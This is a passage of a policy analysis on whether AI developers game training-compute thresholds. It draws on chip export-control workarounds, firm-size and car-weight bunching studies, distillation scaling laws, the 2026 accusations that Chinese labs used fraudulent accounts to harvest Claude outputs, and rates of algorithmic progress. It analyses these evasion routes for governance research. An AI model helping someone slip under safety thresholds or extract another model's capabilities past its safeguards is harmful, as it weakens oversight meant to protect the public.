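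A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes this as circumvention of the existing restrictions, and in November 2026 the US government issued a rule to stop it. The rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a combined performance of more than 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, which would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

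The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so an operator might be able to stay below it by splitting its network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider whether their sites count as one and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. Operators might separate it simply to make compliance easier to demonstrate, and it is too early to know how they will respond to the rule.

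### French firms and Japanese cars

The chip case gives unusually clear evidence of intent, but mostly from one company. In other fields, economists have measured responses to thresholds across thousands of firms and products.

In France, a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers, and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that between 1995 and 2007, more than twice as many French firms had 49 employees as had 50.

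Garicano and colleagues estimated what the duties cost using a 1978 model by Robert Lucas, in which better managers run larger firms. Without the duties, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. The actual number of firms bulged just below 50 employees, dropped sharply, and then followed a lower curve, because firms above the threshold also employed fewer people than they otherwise would have. They calculated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, which for a firm with 50 employees is a little more than one extra salary.

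Some of the bulge came from misreporting. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later compared different official records and concluded that many firms near the threshold had reported fewer employees than they had. A bulge in reported training compute could likewise mix real changes with misreporting.

Japan's fuel-economy standards led manufacturers to make some cars heavier. Heavier cars had easier targets, which fell in steps as weight increased. Under the standards for 2010, a car weighing 1,265 kg had to travel 16.0 km per litre, but one weighing 1,266 kg had to travel only 13.0. A manufacturer could make compliance much easier by adding a few kilograms to a car just below a weight cutoff.

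Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used a bunching test on cars sold in Japan between 2001 and 2013. They found that cars clustered just above the weights at which government standards changed. When the government introduced new standards that changed at different weights, the clusters moved to those weights, which preferences for particular weights would not explain.

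Ito and Sallee estimated that the rule led manufacturers to make about 10% of cars heavier, by an average of 110 kg. The added weight worked against the purpose of the standards because heavier cars use more fuel, and it also made the cars more dangerous to people outside them. This was a strong failure in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, although the standards as a whole may still have saved fuel.

### What makes a response large

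The size of the duty matters most when it is otherwise easy to stay under the threshold. Nvidia risked losing most of its Chinese data-centre sales unless it redesigned its chips, which justified three rounds of new products in about a year. The French duties were much smaller, but many firms still stayed at 49 employees because a firm that would otherwise have had 51 gave up very little by doing so.

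Current compute thresholds are closer to the French case than to the chip controls, because a developer that crosses one can still sell its model. Even the EU fines only developers that neglect their duties. A French firm also takes on its main duties the first time it crosses the threshold, much as a developer pays for most of its safety framework with its first covered model. The incentive to stay below the threshold is therefore strongest for a company about to cross it for the first time.

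Adjustment was cheap in all three cases. Nvidia could disable parts of a processor it had already designed. The H20 uses 78 of the 144 processing blocks on the H100's chip, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Nvidia could also spread the cost of the redesign over more than a million chips, and it kept selling the H100 elsewhere.

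A developer usually trains one large model and sells it around the world. If it makes the model less capable to avoid a European obligation, it also has a weaker product to sell in America and Asia, and training a second version for Europe could cost almost as much as the first. A small cut in training compute costs little, but a large one requires a better training method. The developer can then reuse that method for every later model, so the first large cut is much more expensive than the next.

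Car makers can weigh a car to the kilogram, and Nvidia knew the H20's performance before it made the first one. Under the 2022 rule, exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer advertised. Developers can't control training compute as precisely. They can plan pretraining compute closely with 6ND, but reinforcement learning may take longer than expected, and later fine-tuning adds to the total that counts under the law. A cautious developer would leave a margin, which would spread any cluster of models over a wider range below the threshold.

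Companies that can precisely control a product's specifications don't always set them just below a regulatory limit. Nvidia cut the A800's interconnect speed to 400 GB/s, a third below the 600 GB/s limit, so an economist who looked only at chips between 550 and 600 GB/s would have missed the A800.

Training compute is also harder to verify than the performance of a chip. A laboratory can test an H200 and confirm its speed, but no one can measure from a finished model how many operations were used to train it. As with the French firms, the easiest way to get below the threshold may be to report a lower number, and some developers could do this without lying where the rules let them choose how to estimate compute.

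The remaining condition is how much time firms have to adapt. France has required works councils at 50 employees since 1946, so firms have had decades to learn how to stay below the threshold. American officials revised the chip limits after a year and deliberately gave companies little notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. It also acknowledged that it might need to re-evaluate its technical limits. Frequent changes shortened the period in which each chip design was useful, but they didn't prevent a response, since Nvidia had the H20 ready within weeks of the revision.

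Compute thresholds change more slowly than the chip limits did. The American threshold has not changed since 2023, so developers have had time to plan several generations of models around it. In that respect, compute thresholds are at least as easy to game as the chip limits were, but most developers have less reason to do so because penalties are low and a weaker model would earn less. That would change if a government banned training runs above a threshold instead of requiring paperwork for them, because developers would then have to choose, as Nvidia did, between staying under the limit and losing the sale.

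## Does distillation carry capability under a compute threshold?

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A student that acquires much of its teacher's ability will be more capable than its own training compute suggests. In the toy model, it has a higher A, partly because of the compute used to train the teacher, which the student's legal total may leave out.

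### Learning from probabilities and from text

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the token that actually came next. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The loss for one token is:

L = −Σₐ p_T(a) · log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p_T(a) is the teacher's probability for that token, and p_S(a) is the student's.

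Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The teacher gives 60% to "mat", 30% to "floor" and 10% to "roof", while the student gives 40%, 30% and 30%. With natural logarithms the loss is 1.03, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. If the real text continued with "mat", ordinary training would only teach the student to make "mat" more likely. The teacher's probabilities also show that "floor" is three times as likely as "roof", so the student learns more from each token.

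Companies that sell online access to a model usually don't share these probabilities. Outsiders therefore have the teacher write answers, preferably with reasoning included, and train the student to predict that text with the ordinary loss. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) classes both methods as "off-policy" because the student learns from text it did not write.

In a newer variant, the student attempts a problem first and the teacher grades the attempt. Alibaba reported in 2025 that a small Qwen3 model trained this way scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition, compared with 55.0% after training on finished text. Training this way took about a tenth as much compute as reinforcement learning.

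### When a teacher saves compute

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when distillation beats ordinary pretraining. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's loss. In simplified notation:

L_S = L_T + G · (a/N_S^α + b/D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, N_S is the student's size and D_S is the number of tokens it learns from. The constants a, b, α, β and γ are fitted. With a larger student and more training data, the term in brackets shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

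G stands for a longer expression that rises as the teacher improves. A very strong teacher is harder for a student to imitate, so beyond some point a better teacher produces a worse student. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

The compute cost has three parts:

C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

The three terms are, in order, the compute to train the student, to run the teacher over the student's data, and to train the teacher, which has N_T parameters and was trained on D_T tokens. The approximation slightly underestimates compute for long texts because it omits the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) adds a term for this work.

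If only the student's training counts, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training for the same compute, until there is enough compute or data for ordinary training to catch up. That point comes later for larger students. If the teacher's training counts too, distillation always does worse than using all the compute for ordinary training. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is worthwhile only if the teacher already exists or has other uses.

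A law that leaves out the teacher's training therefore makes distillation look more efficient than it is. The size of this effect near the legal thresholds is uncertain, because training the largest model in the study on the longest dataset would take about 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the EU threshold. Busbridge and colleagues also measured loss on ordinary web text, and that loss may not reflect what a student gains from a teacher's worked solutions.

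### Three totals for one student

Suppose a developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

A teacher with 500 billion active parameters supplies the probabilities, or writes the text, for all 10 trillion tokens:

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP

Suppose also that the teacher's own training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| What counts | Total (FLOP) | EU threshold (10^25) | American thresholds (10^26) |
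|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| All of this and training the teacher | 5.1 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The European Commission leaves out the teacher's training but counts the generation of private synthetic data. If the teacher wrote the text, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the student is over the EU threshold. If the teacher only assigned probabilities to existing text, the developer has not obviously generated any data. But the Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which seems to include this work. The developer could stay under the threshold by using the teacher for only 8 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

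The student model is far below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even if a court also counted the compute used to run the teacher, the total would be only about an eighth of the threshold.

New York's original RAISE Act also covered distilled models, but only if their own compute cost more than $5 million. At the toy model's invented price of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, training the student costs $1.8 million, and running the teacher brings the total to $11.8 million. The original Act would therefore have covered the student only if the cost of running the teacher counted. The final version, like California's law, does not apply to the student.

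There is good reason to leave out the teacher's training. One teacher can have thousands of students, and counting 5 × 10^26 FLOP toward each would put even a small company's customer-service model over every threshold. The exclusion is harder to justify when a developer trains the teachers itself for one student. According to Hugging Face, most leading developers now do something like this: they use reinforcement learning to train separate expert models in different skills, then distil the experts into one model. The EU would count that reinforcement learning if the developer applied it directly to the final model, but apparently does not count it when the developer applies it to the teachers.

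### How much the students learn

DeepSeek provided the best-known example in January 2025. It had its reasoning model R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them, and used the result to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (TheSequence, *The Trace Is the Teacher*, 2026). DeepSeek's own report compared these models with R1 and with a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning without distillation.

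| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within 10 points of R1 on all three tests and easily beat the model trained without a teacher. The smallest student learned much less, and its science score was not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

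Running the teacher took very little compute. If the solutions averaged 10,000 tokens, R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, used about 6 × 10^20 FLOP to write them. Even a rule that counted this compute would hardly change a student's total.

However, distilling R1 did not carry capability across a legal threshold, because R1 itself took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below both thresholds. Pretraining the student, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, had already taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as training its teacher.

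Developers have since needed fewer examples. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on 100,000 of that model's solutions. The resulting models consistently beat those trained on 800,000 examples from R1.

Results from smaller students are more mixed. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The student's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and answers without the reasoning raised it to only 3.4%. The 0.8% starting score suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required format before this training, so some of the gain may not come from better mathematics. On MATH, a harder set, the student reached only 12% to 16%, compared with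 11% after training on questions and answers alone.

A student's size also affects how much help it needs. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured how often students could finish a correct solution when given only part of the reasoning. The rate was 71% at 0.6 billion parameters, 85% at 1.7 billion and 92% at 4 billion, and the benefit of distillation shrank as the rate rose. If this pattern continued, a student near 10^26 FLOP would gain little from a teacher on such problems. But it could be learning much harder tasks and still have plenty of room to improve on them.

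### Broad ability or tested tasks?

R1's students did well in mathematics, science and programming, but all three subjects have clear right answers and suit step-by-step reasoning. What a student learns can depend heavily on the teacher and the task. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared students with 0.6 billion parameters that learned to summarise and label articles. A student of a reasoning model scored about 18 points higher on summaries than a student of an ordinary model of the same size, and the second student did no better than an untrained one. No teacher was best for every task. Some of the comparisons rest on only 22 test items.

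Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports much broader gains. It says the company's own experiments found that distilling a leading model can help a student achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the training examples contain little about either subject. If so, a student far below a compute threshold could acquire the abilities that worry legislators most, without its teacher's safeguards. But Anthropic gives no scores for these experiments, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from distilling its models.

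Ordinary benchmarks cannot settle the question, because developers choose training examples with popular tests in mind. A better experiment would be to distil a model on mathematics and programming alone, then compare student and teacher on unpublished tests in unrelated fields.

### The 2026 allegations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

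In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had collected another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare. By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers and gave much larger figures for some of them:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
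| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. It said that SenseTime had bought transcripts from resellers and that MiniMax had set up a shell company that sold access to American models.

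The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The advisory also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. Estimating DeepSeek's training compute from 6ND similarly leaves out the compute used to produce that data.

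Some details in the advisory seem wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but both came out months after V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later updates.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The three companies accused in February had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, described distillation as a standard industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder", according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Neither the ministry's reply nor Tian's addresses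 the account records on which Anthropic based its accusations.

### How much did it help?

The number of exchanges measures the developers' effort rather than how much their models improved. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, tried to estimate the improvement in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response to the February allegations. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the other two companies together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thought could meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had about 20 billion tokens. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies' abilities.

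Claude's size is secret, but a teacher with 500 billion active parameters would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate 400 billion tokens, or 4% of the EU threshold. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were of similar length, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens and take up to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to generate. If Alibaba trained a single model on all those tokens, the compute used to generate them could determine whether the model crosses the EU threshold.

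In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important. Developers mainly use a teacher's text to start a model off on a new kind of task. Most of the work comes afterwards, in filtering data and in reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn largely from its own attempts. Open research projects have also struggled to benefit from the strongest teachers, and a smaller model is often the better teacher. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the US agencies say that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data to train it.

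*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar case and points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without starting from any worked solutions. That version was less efficient to train and somewhat erratic, but it worked. Zyphra distils other companies' models, so its researchers have an interest in the debate too.

Lambert's argument about where most of the work lies is persuasive, but a good start from distillation can still save a developer a lot of trial and error. The public evidence doesn't show how much, because nobody outside these companies can compare a Chinese model with the same model trained without Claude's outputs. Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a rough test. In October the company said they had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If distillation is the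 core of Chinese development, the accused companies' next models should fall further behind. If they keep pace, Lambert is probably right, unless the companies have found other models to distill.

### Cost, access or law?

Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies suggest that the Chinese developers were trying to stay below a compute threshold. Cost is the simplest explanation. The Zyphra essay says developers prefer to distil models because hiring human experts to write solutions is slow and far more expensive. The US agencies cite lower spending and shorter development times.

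Access to chips is another likely motive. Lambert calls distillation a "shortcut to more compute", because a developer that buys a teacher's answers is in effect using the teacher's chips. For a Chinese company under American export controls, he says, getting around a ban on using a model is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips. This would be the kind of response to law that Lucas described, but to export controls rather than a compute threshold.

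Not every Chinese developer chose to distill rivals' models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred his researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress as a result. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers depend on distillation more than large technology companies do, and that losing it would be only a temporary setback. But Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, ran the biggest distillation campaign that Anthropic has measured.

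American developers distil their own models for commercial reasons too. Lambert thinks internal distillation helps explain why Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was better than its larger model, Opus, for a time. The same practice may help explain why many of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, although the company has not said so.

A developer could in principle train a teacher above a compute threshold, keep it private and sell only students below the threshold. The developer would gain little in California, because training the teacher would already bring it under the law. A company that distils someone else's model has more to gain, since it can acquire some of the capability without crossing the threshold. It also avoids the cost of training a teacher, so it would have a strong reason to distil even without a threshold.

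## How much decoupling would have happened without any rule?

Nearly every method that gets more capability from the same compute, such as distillation, is useful to developers with or without a law. Attributing decoupling to a threshold therefore requires an estimate of how fast compute and capability were already decoupling.

### How fast methods improve

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 200 test results from language models of 2012 to 2023. They fitted scaling laws that allowed for better methods, and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year (95% confidence interval about 1.8 to 5.3). President Biden signed his order in October 2023, at the end of this period, so the estimate is close to a pure measure of drift.

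Estimates that include newer models are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then related capability to compute. In simplified notation:

K = m · ln(C) + b

K is a model's capability on their scale and C is its training compute. The slope m is the capability that extra compute adds when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. They estimated m at 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models. They used these families because Meta trained the models in each one at several sizes with the same recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so each year the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

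The answer depends heavily on m. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of about 4, and the Llama 3.1 models about 20. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and Denain's team left out distilled models because their low training compute would have made methods look better than they were.

MIRI's range of 16 to 60 is for what it calls catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. For each level of capability, its analyst drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives 16 and a weighted average gives 60. The analyst expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

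Lines like these often rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Repeated every month, that gain would compound to a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. The essay's best guess, from February 2026, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

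The lowest recent figure comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach put the gain at about 1.6 times a year, or 2.2 times with better training data included.

Part of the gap between small and large models may be real. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had found between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and could explain less than a tenfold gain. The largest improvement was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If this advantage keeps growing with scale, much of the apparent progress from new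 ideas comes from a few old ones that save more compute as training runs grow. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so applying the result to modern models means extrapolating very far.

### What two years of drift do to a fixed line

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a 10^26 FLOP training run done two years later will have 10^26 × g² FLOP of effective compute, relative to the methods used at the start.

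| Yearly gain (g) | Source | Effective compute of a 10^26 run after two years | Compute that then matches an original 10^26 run | Time for efficiency to reach 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, small models | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 19 months |
| 2.8 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 8 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 9 months |
| 6 | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5 months |
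| 10 | Epoch AI | 10^28 | 10^24 | 4 months |
| 20 | MIRI | 4 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 3 months |

The last column refers to the toy model, in which a developer got under the American threshold by raising its efficiency to 2.1. Even at the lowest rate, ordinary progress raises efficiency that much in 19 months. At Epoch AI's rate, a developer can match a two-year-old model trained with 10^26 FLOP while using a tenth of the EU threshold.

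Compute budgets have grown too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more models every year even as the models below it become more capable.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

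OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and soon retired, used ten times as much as GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold.

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and was better at many useful tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If the old trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o, a base model from 2024, and that the gains came from later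 training.

This resembles the toy model's middle developer, which cut its compute from 2 × 10^26 FLOP and kept its capability, but Epoch AI's explanation does not involve the law. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had paid $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for later training could now pay $20 million for pretraining and the same $2 million for later training.

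OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and the public had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023.

The dates also fit a commercial explanation better than a legal one. President Trump revoked the federal threshold in January 2025, and Governor Newsom did not sign California's until September. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, when no American threshold was in force. The EU's duties began that month, but OpenAI could have avoided them only by training GPT-5 with less than half the compute of GPT-4.

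Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth would then push up the whole budget. As of mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and a reliable compute figure for it would be a good test of the commercial explanation. If that explanation is right, the figure should be well above GPT-4.5's, whereas a developer avoiding California's law would have stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

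Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning compute toward their thresholds, so moving compute there from pretraining helps a developer stay under a threshold only because reinforcement learning has recently added more capability per FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more compute for initial training still improves models, though improvements increasingly come from later techniques.

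### From training to inference

Inference compute is different because none of the thresholds counts it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could match models above it if its users let it compute for longer. But the gains level off unless researchers find ways for the model to use the extra time. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it.

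Inference also uses compute for every answer. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, saving 9 × 10^25, and makes up the difference with 10,000 extra tokens of reasoning per answer. With 100 billion active parameters, each answer takes an extra 2 × 10^15 FLOP, so the saving is gone after 45 billion answers. OpenAI has around a billion users, who would use it up with 45 questions each. For a popular product, avoiding a safety report this way would therefore use more compute than it saved. The extra inference would take little compute for someone who needed only a few thousand very good answers, perhaps a criminal looking for software flaws.

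The cost of those answers is also falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes this point in reply to Toby Ord, a researcher who argues that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to make use of longer, more expensive answers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after research had the larger share the year before. This is weak evidence of substitution, because inference includes all customer use and would have grown with the number of users even if models had reasoned no longer than before.

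### Hooker's critique and the first filter

These shifts are close to what Sara Hooker had in mind in her 2024 essay against compute thresholds. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) and concluded that thresholds written into law were "shortsighted".

Hooker then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, whose *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) set out her case for policymakers. Cohere argued that capability depends on data quality, architecture and later training as well as compute, and that risk depends on factors besides capability, such as where people use a model and what its developer did to make it safe. It also warned that developers might game the thresholds instead of addressing risks.

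Its evidence on capability includes small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B and the older Falcon 180B. But these comparisons are by size, while the laws set their thresholds in compute. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion, which gives 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon was 22 times larger but took only about five times as much compute. A fivefold reduction in the seven months between the two releases is still large, though Falcon may have been a poor model for its compute.

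Heim and Koessler concede that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and that techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. But they argue that a threshold is only a first filter. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

That expectation has held up less well than the rest of their argument. They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Within months of their paper, reasoning models had changed both how large that share was and how useful it was. A tenfold saving from one family of techniques is closer to a sudden change than a gradual one.

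Whether a compute threshold still works as a filter depends on which models it misses. If the most capable models always used the most compute, a threshold would catch them first and miss only models that matched older ones, which regulators would already have had a chance to study. McCandlish's disclosure that some frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP seriously weakens this defence. The defence is stronger in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower than California's and the Commission can designate models below it. Hooker's claim that the relation between compute and capability is unstable now looks right, but instability alone does not show that developers are gaming the rule.

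### Separating a response from drift

An economist would look for a comparison group, developers that improved their methods over the same period without the same legal incentive. In the toy model's terms:

effect of the law = change in log₁₀(A) near the threshold − change in log₁₀(A) elsewhere

Suppose efficiency rises tenfold over two years among developers near the threshold and sixfold among the rest. If both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, the law would have raised efficiency among developers near the threshold by a factor of about 1.7 (10 ÷ 6).

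Errors in the data would hide an effect of that size. When outsiders estimate a model's compute from its test scores, they are typically off by a factor of 2.2. Even if such errors are random, the economist would need nearly 40 models in each of four groups (near the threshold and elsewhere, before the law and after) to tell a factor of 1.7 from chance, and there are far too few models near 10^26 FLOP for that.

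If methods save more compute in larger runs, as Gundlach and Fogelson's experiments suggest, efficiency will rise faster at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^24 even without a law. The comparison group should therefore include models well above the threshold. Ordinary drift would make the gains increase steadily with scale, whereas avoidance would produce a bump near the threshold.

Another approach is to compare the dates of the laws with changes in AI progress, but coincidences in timing can easily mislead. Ho and Denain's team looked for a sudden change in the progress of leading models and found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, six months after President Biden's order. The first reasoning models, which came out shortly after the change, are a much better explanation than the order. The method is also prone to false alarms, as it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

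It is hard to measure a law's effect by comparing developers it covers with developers it doesn't, because methods spread. If a threshold leads an American developer to find a technique that uses less compute, and a Chinese developer copies it, both improve and the law appears to have had no effect. Export controls also give Chinese developers their own reason to save compute.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, come closest to such a comparison, although they asked a different question. They estimated how much of each company's research spending on compute went into the final training of released models, which is the part that thresholds mostly count. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at China's Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A developer avoiding a threshold might well shift spending from final runs to experiments, so OpenAI's low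 share is compatible with avoidance. But its figure is for 2024, before the EU's duties or any state law applied. The low share could also reflect OpenAI's position at the frontier, where a company has to find out for itself what works, while followers can copy. The differences may also mean nothing, since the estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

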